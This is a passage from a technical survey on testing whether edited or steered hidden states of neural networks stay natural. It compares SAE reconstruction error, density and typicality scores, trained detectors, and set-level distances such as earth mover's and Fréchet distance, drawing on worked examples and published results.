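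Within one SAE, then, larger errors tend to do more damage. Between SAEs the relationship can break down. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the network's output rather than the hidden state. Lee and Heimersheim note that their reconstructions are generally far from the original states but change the output little. When they extended these errors, the output changed little up to a length of about 50, then changed sharply. (The average distance between two natural states at that layer was 82.)

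A high reconstruction error on the original state can also be a sign that an edit will go wrong. Chatzoudis and colleagues steered CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by amplifying the SAE features that each image activated. The steering raised accuracy by 3.6 and 4.3 percentage points in two versions of CLIP on a dataset where the average FVU was 0.21, but lowered it by 3.0 and 5.8 points on a set of bird photographs where the FVU was 1.93. They added a gate that switches the steering off for any image whose FVU is above the 99th percentile of the calibration images. The table shows accuracy on four datasets that were not used to train the SAE.

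| Images | No steering | Steering on every image | Steering with the gate | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7.0% |
| Food101 | 80.7% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 0.9% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 85.5% |

The gate prevented the large losses, mainly by switching steering off for almost every image. It also switched steering off for almost all the food photographs, where steering helped slightly. A stricter gate at the 90th percentile steered only 54% of the satellite images, yet accuracy fell to 30.4%, lower than when all of them were steered. A high FVU therefore shows that this kind of image is unlike the SAE's training data, which is a reason for caution, but it does not predict that steering will do harm. The gate also runs before the edit, so it does not test whether the steered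 state is natural.

Running the network on the reconstruction usually hurts its performance. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, replacing CLIP's states with SAE reconstructions cut accuracy from 57% to 36% or lower, while adding the steering vector to the original state raised it to 58%. An SAE-based edit should therefore keep the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) take the 16 most active features for each prompt, remove random subsets of them and measure the network's response. The sparse autoencoder (SAE)'s decoder adds up the features' contributions, but their effects on the output need not add up, because later layers can make one feature's effect depend on another. In one steering experiment, a model that summed the individual effects produced a ranking of feature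 combinations that had a correlation of 0.59 with the true ranking. Including interactions between pairs raised this to 0.78. A comparison of six matched SAEs showed that measuring reconstruction quality cannot replace measuring these interactions.

### States built from SAE features

If SAE features were independent building blocks, any sparse combination of them would make a plausible state. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested this idea at an early layer of GPT-2 small. They took a natural state, listed its active features and swapped them for others in one of two ways:

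- The baseline version replaces each feature with one that is active about equally often, and keeps the original activation.
- The structured version first replaces the strongest feature, then chooses the others so that their angles to it match those in the natural state.

The decoder turns each list into a synthetic state that is a sparse sum of decoder directions, so an SAE's reconstruction error gives little reason to reject the state.

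The first test moved natural states step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the final layer's state changed fastest. This was step 41 on average when the target was another natural state. The table compares the distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when they are identical.

| Target | Average step | Gap from natural targets |
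|---|---|---|
| Structured synthetic state | 43 | 0.11 |
| Baseline synthetic state | 50 | 0.28 |
| Random draw from a Gaussian with natural mean and covariance | 52 | 0.45 |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that natural states have an internal structure that a bag of features lacks. However, the structured states also lay closer to the starting points than the baseline states did. When they measured progress as a share of the distance to the target, the gaps were 0.22 for structured states and 0.27 for baseline states. States made from randomly chosen features did slightly better than both, at 0.19. The benefit of matching the angles is therefore much less certain than the table suggests.

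The second test gives clearer evidence that the synthetic states, which are made entirely of SAE features, are unnatural. Small changes to a natural state have little effect on the final layer, but the synthetic states were much more sensitive. The structured ones were about as sensitive as random Gaussian draws, and the baseline ones were even more so. SAE reconstruction error accounted for very little of the difference. The experiment covered only one layer of a small model.

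### A geometry-aware autoencoder

An autoencoder can also serve as a definition of the activation manifold. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, define it as the set of all states that the decoder can produce. (Diffusion models of activations, which the next section covers, learn a distribution instead of a surface.) The distance from an edited state to this manifold is

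min over codes z of ‖h′ − f(z)‖

The reconstruction error is at least the distance from the hidden state to the nearest state the decoder can produce, because the reconstruction is itself one of those states. The error can be larger than this distance if the encoder produces a poor code, so searching over codes z for the closest decoder output gives a more accurate score. The search should be limited to codes like those of natural states, since the decoder can also turn strange codes into strange states.

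Oozeer and colleagues use a geometry-aware autoencoder, which has to preserve distances between states as well as rebuild them. In one version, the distances follow paths through neighbouring hidden states. In the other, they compare the network's outputs. If p and q are the output probabilities for two prompts, restricted to the relevant words (such as the seven days) plus an "other" category, the distance between their codes should match the Hellinger distance:

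d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

To steer from one concept to another, the method looks for the shortest path, measured in the code, and inserts 50 states from that path into Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks come from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* and include questions about days, months, letters and ages. The table shows the distance between the resulting outputs and a curve through the model's natural outputs, summed along the path, so lower is better.

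| Task | Straight line | Curve through class means | Autoencoder trained on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The new method did much better with 7 or 12 possible answers and worse with 22 or 91. It also moved the model to the intended answer more strongly on all four tasks. But the comparison is uneven, because the two older methods changed only 64 principal components of the state, while the new one replaced all 4,096 coordinates. Autoencoders restricted to the same 64 components, including a plain one, did no better than the straight line. Without a version of the older methods that also replaces the whole state, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the learned geometry.

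These results also give little evidence about whether the steered states are natural. In the formula for the learned distance, a direction that the encoder compresses adds almost nothing to the length of a path, so a path can move far in that direction and still count as short. When the codes reflect only outputs, this includes any direction that doesn't affect the output. The paper's glossary incorrectly claims that moving off the manifold adds a lot of distance because the encoder compresses those directions.

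Some evidence suggests that natural outputs tend to come from natural hidden states. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, paths optimised only to produce natural outputs also roughly followed the curve of natural hidden states, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays. Paths with natural outputs could still stray from natural states, however, and Oozeer and colleagues evaluate theirs by the outputs alone. Scoring the 50 inserted states by reconstruction error and nearest-neighbour distance would directly test whether they stay near natural ones.

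## Density models and out-of-distribution detectors

Reconstruction error shows whether an edited state lies near a learned surface, but not whether natural states are common or rare on that part of it. A density model estimates this by assigning a density p(h) to every point h in activation space. This density is a probability per unit of volume, although people often call it the probability of h. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) points out that one has to integrate the density over a region to get a probability. Densities in high-dimensional spaces are often extremely large or small, so researchers work with log p(h), the log-likelihood.

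### Four kinds of density model

A kernel density estimate places a small Gaussian bump of width b on each of the n reference states and averages the bumps:

p(h) = (1/n) · Σ N(h; xᵢ, b²I)

Only the width b has to be fitted, usually by maximising the average log-likelihood of held-out states. If the states form a ring, the estimate correctly gives its centre a low density. In thousands of dimensions, though, the estimate turns into nearest-neighbour distance. If natural states have 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, the squared distances between them have a standard deviation of about 181. With b = 1, a reference state whose squared distance is 181 smaller than another's gets e⁹⁰ times the weight, so the closest state alone determines the result. A width of 10 evens out the weights, but each bump is then ten times as wide as the natural spread and blurs the distribution's structure.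 The method also has to store every reference state. At 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 states take about 1.6 gigabytes, and each query compares the edited state with all of them.

A Gaussian mixture replaces the n bumps with a few large components, each with its own weight π, mean μ and covariance Σ. The usual fitting procedure alternates between two steps: it estimates how much each component contributes to each reference state, then updates the components to match. Component k contributes a log density of

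log πₖ − ½ (Dₖ² + log det Σₖ + d log 2π)

where Dₖ is the Mahalanobis distance from that component. With a single component, the mixture ranks states exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. With several, it can follow a ring or a set of clusters. However, every component has its own covariance matrix to estimate, with 8.4 million separate entries in 4,096 dimensions.

The log det Σₖ term can also mislead, because it raises the log density of states near tight clusters. Suppose two equally common clusters in 100 dimensions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 per coordinate. A state with a D² of 200 from the tight cluster is about seven standard deviations above the mean D² of that cluster's members, which is 100. Its log density is still 19 higher than that of a typical member of the loose cluster. The edited state's percentile should therefore be calculated relative to held-out states from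 the same cluster.

A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns natural states into draws from a standard Gaussian. Its log density is exact:

log p(h) = log N(f(h); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂h|

The determinant accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space around h. Training maximises the average log p(h) over the reference states. Many flows make the determinant easy to compute by using coupling layers, which leave half the coordinates unchanged and use them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The log-determinant is then the sum of the log scales. Scoring a state takes one pass through the network, but every layer has to carry all d coordinates because an invertible network cannot discard information.

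A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise. Researchers add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to natural states and train the network to recover the originals. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the formula that links this task to density:

best estimate of the original = h_σ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(h_σ)

Here h_σ is the noisy state and p_σ is the density of noisy states. A trained denoiser therefore gives the direction in which density rises fastest, but not the density itself. This direction is enough to generate new states or move an edited state towards natural ones. The simplest way to score a single state is to add noise to it several times and average the denoiser's squared error. *Diffuse to Detect* (2026) does this to screen computer chips for defects, using a fixed set of medium noise levels and one network pass per level.

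### High likelihood and typicality

The state with the highest density can be far from nearly all the states that occur. In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density is highest at the mean, about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie about √1,000, or 31.6, from the mean, because far more volume lies at that distance. If an edit replaces a state with the average of 100 unrelated natural states, the result lies only about 3.2 from the mean. Its log-likelihood is about 495 higher than that of a typical natural state, so a check that flags only low densities will give this edit a nearly perfect score. The averaged states in the verbal-confidence study are edits of this kind.

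Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar problem in trained models. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured log-likelihood in bits per coordinate, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 bits and pictures of house numbers only 2.39, so the flow assigned a higher density to the unfamiliar pictures. The difference is about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 coordinates of an image. The same problem appeared in two other kinds of model, but a flow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

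Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap for simplified flows by the location and variance of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's density. Data that vary less around a similar mean get a higher density, just as states near the centre of a Gaussian do. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the pattern as a preference for "simpler" data. Edits that simplify a state, for example by averaging it or deleting features, may raise its density in the same way.

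Typicality tests address this by flagging densities that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, compare a batch of M examples with the model's entropy H, the average of −log p over natural data:

| (1/M) · Σ (−log p(hⱼ)) − H | ≤ ε

They estimate H from the training data, which worked markedly better than using samples from the model. To set ε, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out natural data and measure how far each batch's average is from H.

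The test needed batches to work well. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and all batches of ten. It failed where familiar and unfamiliar data had the same likelihoods. One model trained on pictures of clothing gave letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only about 1% of letter batches, even with 25 pictures per batch. A researcher who applies one edit to many prompts can also test the edited states in batches, but states that are too likely and too unlikely may cancel in the average, so it is safer to look at the individual values too.

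*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version for single states that uses the gradient from a diffusion model:

T(h) = ‖∇ log p(h)‖² / κ(h)

where κ(h) is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p along the coordinates. For a standard Gaussian, T is ‖h‖²/d, which is about 1 for typical samples and 0 at the mean. Other distributions have other typical values.

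*LACToS* (2026) cites earlier evidence that typicality detects unusual images better than likelihood does, especially in high dimensions. But typicality still reduces a state to one number. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, a state with 31.6 in its first coordinate and 0 in all the others has exactly the typical density and a T of 1, although it is 31.6 standard deviations out along that first coordinate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that the choice of number is arbitrary. The Gaussian's mean looks abnormal when measured by length but normal when measured by the average of its coordinates.

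### Why the ranking depends on the coordinates

Density is probability divided by volume, and volume depends on the coordinates. If we describe the points of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian by their direction and their distance r from the mean, the density gains a factor of r⁹⁹⁹. It then peaks at r ≈ 31.6 and is zero at the mean, where it was highest in the original coordinates, even though the states themselves haven't changed.

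Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that even a perfect density model can rank points in any order, depending on the coordinates used to represent them. If a distribution's density is positive everywhere on a convex region, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, stretching and compressing space along a single coordinate can make the new density equal that score at every point. Typicality tests are also vulnerable, because Le Lan and Dinh construct a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of an ordinary point and an unusual one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

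The theorem shows that accurate density estimation is not enough to make density scores work on hidden states, but it does not show that the scores fail. A linear change of coordinates multiplies every density by the same factor, so rotating, whitening or standardising the states does not alter their true ranking by density, although it can alter a poor estimate of that ranking. Nonlinear changes do alter the ranking, so the same edit may have an ordinary density before a nonlinear layer and an extreme one after it, even when the layer loses no information. However, the transformations in the proofs are contrived, whereas hidden states come in the coordinates that the network uses. The proofs also exclude states that lie strictly outside the region natural states can occupy, and these stay outside under any invertible change of coordinates.

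Le Lan and Dinh find a density ratio, p_natural(h) / p_background(h), the most promising remedy. The volume factor appears in both densities and cancels, so the ratio is the same in all coordinates. However, someone has to specify the background distribution, which is a guess about what unnatural states look like.

Li and colleagues show that guessing how unusual values differ from natural ones can improve detection. In their example, natural values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unusual ones a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. Flagging values with a low natural density gives an AUROC of 0.86, while flagging high values gives 0.92 because it uses the direction of the shift. A better density model can also be a worse detector. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to an image classifier's hidden states, with one component per class, and then gradually replaced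 the fitted covariances with the identity matrix. This steadily worsened the mixture's fit to natural states but improved its detection of unfamiliar images.

### The Generative Latent Prior

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models, which they call Generative Latent Priors (GLPs), on one billion hidden states from Llama language models. They took the states from the middle layer, at every token position in web text except each document's opening special token, which has extreme coordinates. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports that extreme values destabilised the training of a similar model, which could then push steered states towards infinity.

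Training repeats three steps:

1. Standardise a natural state to get z₀, and draw Gaussian noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1.
2. Mix them: z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε.
3. Have the network predict ε − z₀ from z_t and t, and reduce its mean squared error.

The trained network generates a state by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in small steps. Luo and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated states and natural ones, which compares the means and covariances of the two sets.

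| States compared with natural ones | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other natural states | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Largest GLP, generated from noise | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions of natural states | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The result for the 1B model is impressive because the SAE had the easier task, since it started from real states. The advantage is much smaller on the 8B model. The measure is also lenient, because a single Gaussian with the natural mean and covariance would score close to the minimum. Yet Giglemiani and colleagues found that samples from such a Gaussian do not behave like natural states in GPT-2.

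In a more demanding test, Luo and colleagues mixed natural states from Llama 8B with an equal share of noise, used the GLP to denoise them in 20 steps, and ran the model's remaining layers on the result. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, which neither method had been trained on, the loss rose by 0.086 with the GLP and 0.222 with the SAE. The GLP evidently restores most of what the noise removes, but its advantage over the SAE depends on the amount of noise, because with very little noise the GLP would have almost nothing to restore.

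The models improve predictably with the computation C spent on training. The training loss followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

so halving the distance to the floor of 0.52 takes about 60 times as much computation. The largest GLP for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, more than the language model it describes. Even so, every training run fitted on a single GPU, and the longest took 5.6 days.

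The main use of the GLP is to correct steered states. After adding the steering vector, the method mixes the state with an equal share of noise and denoises it, hoping to remove unnatural details but keep the intended concept. Luo and colleagues tried this with 500 SAE features, vectors for three personality traits (evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination) and positive sentiment. A language model rated each output's fluency and how strongly it showed the concept.

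In all three settings, correction gave more fluent text at the same concept strength. The comparison must match strength because denoising can undo part of an edit, and weaker steering would produce more fluent text anyway. For the "evil" trait, the corrected edit at a strength of 3 was as fluent as the uncorrected edit at 2, but both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency. In the sentiment task, correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average hidden state, so correction is less useful for milder edits.

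Luo and colleagues did not measure how far the corrected states lie from natural ones, so the more fluent text is indirect evidence that they are more natural. The GLP also treats each token separately, without information about the prompt, so it may turn an edited state into one that is ordinary in web text but wrong for its context.

Luo and colleagues do not use the GLP to score single states, but they suggest, as future work, that a high denoising loss might flag unusual ones. The loss would be simple to calculate, but a low value would not show that a state is typical. Suppose natural states follow a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian and the denoiser is perfect. At t = 0.5, the mixture of the state z₀ and the noise ε contains no information about ε − z₀, so the best prediction is zero and the expected squared error is 1,000 + ‖z₀‖². This is about 2,000 for a natural state and 1,000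 for the mean. The mean also has the lowest loss at every other noise level, so the score needs a lower cut-off as well as an upper one. Li and colleagues found another problem in image models. The loss of a large diffusion model detected unfamiliar plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures.

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does produce a number for single states, but uses it to classify them. It trains a similar model that also takes a text description, such as "Be helpful". To classify a state, the method moves it part of the way towards noise and back under each candidate description, then chooses the description that returns it with the smallest error. This identifies the best-fitting description but doesn't show whether it fits well. The error is also a doubtful measure of naturalness, because it comes from taking a limited number of steps.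 An exact calculation would return every state unchanged under every description.

### Classifiers that separate natural from edited states

A researcher can produce as many edited states as needed, so the background for a density ratio need not be a guess. A classifier trained on equal numbers of natural and edited states estimates

p_natural(h) / (p_natural(h) + p_edited(h))

without modelling either density. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, work out the ideal case. If natural states are Gaussian with covariance Σ and an edit adds m·v, the best detector is linear, and the two groups lie m·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) standard deviations apart on its output. This is the Mahalanobis length of the edit itself. A shift of 5 standard deviations along one principal component, which hardly moves the overall Mahalanobis distance in 2,048 dimensions, gives this detector an AUROC of 0.9998.

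The sensitivity comes from learning what one kind of edit looks like, so the detector may miss other kinds. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven language models to report whether someone had added a concept vector to their hidden states. Each vector was the state for a prompt about the concept minus the mean state for neutral words. After training on 500 concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of edits with 121 new concepts and raised no false alarms on unedited states. The researchers then added vectors of the same length made with other methods.

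| Source of the vector | Cosine with the trained kind | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (trained kind) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the models had learned to detect a direction, not anomalies in general. The last row is weak evidence for this, because the training data included random vectors as cases to ignore. An edit of fixed length would also be a smaller departure along a principal component with a lot of natural variance, which would make it harder to detect by any method. The clearest evidence comes from linear discriminant analysis, which favours directions in which natural states vary little. Its vectors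 should therefore be large departures, yet the models missed 91% of them.

Li and colleagues saw the same limitation when they gave an image classifier an extra class for unfamiliar objects. They trained the network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines.

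A fair test of such a classifier therefore excludes an entire kind of edit from training, rather than just some of the edited states. The natural and edited states should also come from the same prompts, or the classifier may learn to distinguish topics instead. A classifier that passes this test is a good detector for similar edits, but its output is still a poor measure of distance. Once the two groups no longer overlap, it assigns every edited state a probability close to 1 of being edited, whether the edit is two or twenty times as long as needed to separate them.

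### Confidence and energy

Two popular detectors need no training, because they use the scores that a classifier already computes. If ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K are its raw scores for K classes (the logits), then

- confidence = the largest value of exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)
- energy = −log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

A detector can flag an input as unusual when confidence is low or energy is high. Confidence depends only on the differences between the logits, whereas energy also depends on their overall level. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 but does not change the confidence.

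Confidence and energy scores can both rate an edited state as more ordinary the further it moves from natural ones. Suppose a classifier has logits s for "fracture" and 0 for "no fracture", and s lies between −4 and 4 on natural X-rays. An edit along the fracture direction raises s to 30. The confidence is now within 10⁻¹³ of 1 and the energy is −30, so both scores rate the edited state as more ordinary than any natural one. Edits this large are plausible, since Grant and colleagues cite patching experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. Low confidence is also hard to interpret in a language model, because many ordinary sentences can continue in several ways.

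These failures illustrate the broader argument by Li and colleagues that a classifier's confidence measures how strongly it favours one known label over the others, not whether the input resembles the training data. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane as one of them with high confidence, while ordinary photographs that show several objects get low confidence. Across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar images, confidence and energy scores each wrongly accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average, at a cut-off that accepted 95% of ordinary ones.

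Li and colleagues extend the criticism to distances between hidden states, arguing that an unusual input can produce an ordinary hidden state. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same hidden states as cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54. This criticism applies only partly to edits. Checking an edit means asking whether the hidden state itself is unusual, so the loss of information in earlier layers doesn't matter.

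Their other objection to these distances also applies fully here. Only some directions separate unusual states from ordinary ones, and researchers can't tell which from natural data. Choosing the best principal components for a known set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but components chosen for one set made detection worse on others. A researcher who edits a state knows which direction the edit moves it, but side effects in other directions are harder to anticipate, and a detector tuned to the intended change may miss them.

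## Comparing a whole set of edited states with natural ones

Every score so far measures one hidden state at a time. Researchers usually apply an edit to many prompts, though, and the resulting set of states can be unnatural even if each state would score as natural on its own.

Suppose one coordinate takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often in natural states, and an edit sets it to 0 on every prompt. Each edited state equals the natural mean and matches a fifth of natural states, so its Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances are both zero, and it looks normal on its own. But the edit has removed all the variation between prompts, and later layers may depend on that variation.

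Edits can also change the proportions of different clusters. Suppose natural states form two equally common clusters, at 0 and 10, and a researcher patches in whole states, 80% of them from the cluster at 10. Every patched state is natural at its site, but the cluster at 10 is over-represented.

### Earth mover's distance

Imagine the two sets as piles of earth with the same total mass of 1. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is mass times distance moved. For n edited states h′ᵢ and m natural states xⱼ, it is

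W = min over plans γ of Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ · ‖h′ᵢ − xⱼ‖

Here γᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from h′ᵢ to xⱼ. A total mass of 1/n leaves each edited state, and 1/m arrives at each natural state. In one dimension, if the sets are the same size, the optimal plan pairs their states in sorted order. More generally, as Wu (2026) explains in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, the one-dimensional distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves.

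For the coordinate stuck at 0, the distance is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 1.2. For the unbalanced clusters, 30% of the mass has to move a distance of 10, so the distance is 3. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) uses the same reasoning to show that any mismatch in proportions between separated clusters sets a lower bound on the distance.

Earth mover's distance ignores which prompt each state belongs to. If an edit swapped the states of class A and class B prompts, the pooled set could stay the same, making the distance zero, even if the edit was meant to leave the classes alone. The distance also weights movement equally in every direction, whether or not natural states vary in that direction or later layers respond to it.

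Finding the best transport plan is slow for large sets, so researchers often use a Sinkhorn divergence, which smooths the plan to make it easier to compute. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that can handle batches of a million samples on a GPU.

### Fréchet distance

Fréchet distance compares only the means μ and μ′ and the covariances Σ and Σ′ of the two sets:

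F = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr( Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension the formula reduces to (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)², where σ and σ′ are the standard deviations. Researchers widely use the general formula to evaluate image generators, under the name Fréchet Inception Distance.

If both sets are Gaussian, F equals the earth mover's distance with squared distances as the cost. Wu notes that for other shapes, F is a lower bound on that distance. Sampling error aside, a large F therefore means the sets differ, but an F of zero does not show that they match. For example, suppose natural states lie at −1 and 1 in equal numbers, while half the edited states lie at 0 and a quarter at each of −1.41 and 1.41. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so F is zero, although no edited state coincides with a natural one.

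Wu also points out that Fréchet distance combines two faults, implausible members and missing variety, into one number. Precision and recall measure them separately. Both use the k-th-neighbour spheres from the realism score, drawn around every state in a set. Precision is the share of edited states that fall inside the natural states' spheres, and recall is the share of natural states that fall inside the edited states' spheres. The table applies all four measures to the three examples, assuming that many states share each value.

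| Edited set | Earth mover's distance | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the natural mean | 1.2 | 2 | 100% | 20% |
| Two natural clusters, split 20:80 instead of 50:50 | 3 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong positions, but the natural mean and variance | 0.71 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Precision and recall don't detect wrong proportions because they measure only whether a region is occupied. Earth mover's distance detects all three faults, but it needs far more data in high dimensions.

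Any of these measures can miss faults when the data are pooled. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) built two collections of pathology slides with the same overall mix of image tiles, but distributed the tiles differently among the slides. A distance between pooled tiles could not detect the difference, but the distance rose about 320-fold when a network first summarised each slide as one vector. Pooling token states across prompts carries the same risk, so it is worth also comparing one summary vector per prompt and checking each class separately.

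### The natural-against-natural baseline

Two samples of natural states never match exactly, so a set-level distance needs a baseline:

1. Split the natural states into two halves, keeping all the states from one prompt together.
2. Measure the distance between samples from the two halves, each as large as the edited set.
3. Measure the distance from the edited set to one of those samples.
4. Repeat with new splits to see how much both distances vary.

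The baseline can be large. In the two-cluster example, the class proportions of two random samples of 100 natural states differ by about 5.6 percentage points on average, which alone gives an earth mover's distance of 0.56. With more dimensions, the baseline falls more slowly as the sample grows. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves that the distance between n samples and their own distribution can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, the same rate as for nearest-neighbour distance.

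Fréchet distance has a similar problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that for n samples of Gaussian data in d dimensions, the usual estimate can be too high by an amount proportional to d²/n, so an accurate estimate may need on the order of d² samples. For two samples of 50,000 states from a standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions, the expected estimate is about d²/(2n), or 42, although the true distance is zero. An edit would have to shift every state by 6.5 standard deviations in one direction to produce a true distance that large.

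Most of this error is a consistent bias rather than random scatter, so a baseline with the same sample size exposes it. The correction is imperfect because the bias also depends on the shape of each distribution. Chen and colleagues cite an example in 2,048 dimensions where estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order. One remedy is to estimate the distance at two sample sizes and extrapolate. With N states split into separate groups of N/3 and 2N/3,

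F ≈ 2·F(2N/3) − F(N/3)

which cancels the part of the bias that is proportional to 1/n. Another is to measure F within a few principal components. With 64 of them, the bias in the Gaussian example falls from 42 to about 0.04, though the discarded directions then need their own check.

Raw distances also depend on the scale of the hidden states. Bhat and colleagues compared two halves of one image collection using six networks, with 25,000 images per half, and got Fréchet distances from 5.9 to 175.2. They therefore divide each network's distances by its distance between the two halves. When they compared images from two different collections, this reduced the standard deviation across networks from 99% of the mean to 42%. The same division should help when comparing layers.

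Such ratios are comparable only when sample sizes and dimensions are similar. In the Fréchet distances that Luo and colleagues report, SAE reconstructions are 9 times the baseline for Llama 1B but only 2.7 times for Llama 8B. The lower ratio doesn't show that the 8B reconstructions are more natural, because the 8B model has twice as many coordinates, which tends to raise the baseline when the number of states stays at 50,000.

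### Finding the faulty edit

A set-level distance doesn't show which edit went wrong. An earth mover's distance of 1 could mean that all 100 edited states are 1 unit out of place, or that 99 are in place and one is 100 units away. The plan γ shows how far each state would have to move, which can reveal an outlier, but per-state scores can do that too.

A set of edited states can be unnatural as a whole without any single state being responsible. For example, when every edited state is at 0, the plan moves some of them by 2 units and leaves others in place, although they are all identical. Similarly, when a cluster contains too many edited states, nothing distinguishes the surplus states from the others in the cluster.

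### Three kinds of edit compared

Grant and colleagues used earth mover's distance in the survey of three common edits mentioned earlier.

| Edit | Model and layer | Edited states | Natural states compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a mean difference, to change which attribute the model links to which entity | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, every layer | 100 contexts × 4 token positions per layer | States in which the link really is swapped |
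| SAE reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 | The same number of natural states |
| Swapping a learned subspace (Boundless DAS, a form of distributed alignment search) | A 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, one layer | 1,000 | The same number of natural states |

Each edited state was paired with a natural state that the edit was meant to reproduce. The baseline was the distance from these intended states to the natural sample. This comparison is fair because the edited and intended states share the same concept values. The distance from the edited states to the natural sample exceeded the baseline for all three methods, although the result for mean differences is an average over all layers. Several per-state measures, including the local residuals described earlier, also showed differences.

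The survey is too small to rank the methods. Each method had its own task and sample size, and the SAE result comes from one layer and covers reconstructions rather than concept edits.

Grant and colleagues also plotted the states along their first two principal components. For mean differences, they plotted layer 10, where the earth mover's distance was lowest. They note that this distance did not always agree with how divergent the plots looked, so a two-dimensional plot is a poor substitute for a measurement in the full space.

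### The counterfactual latent loss

Distributed alignment search normally learns which subspace to swap by rewarding the correct output, whether or not the edited state is natural. Grant and colleagues add a second objective, the counterfactual latent loss. For each edit, they find natural states that already have the concept values the edited state should have, and average them to get a target, t. The loss for the edited state h′ is

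L = ½‖h′ − t‖² − ½ cos(h′, t)

The first term penalises distance from the target and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. A weight ε sets how much L counts relative to the output objective.

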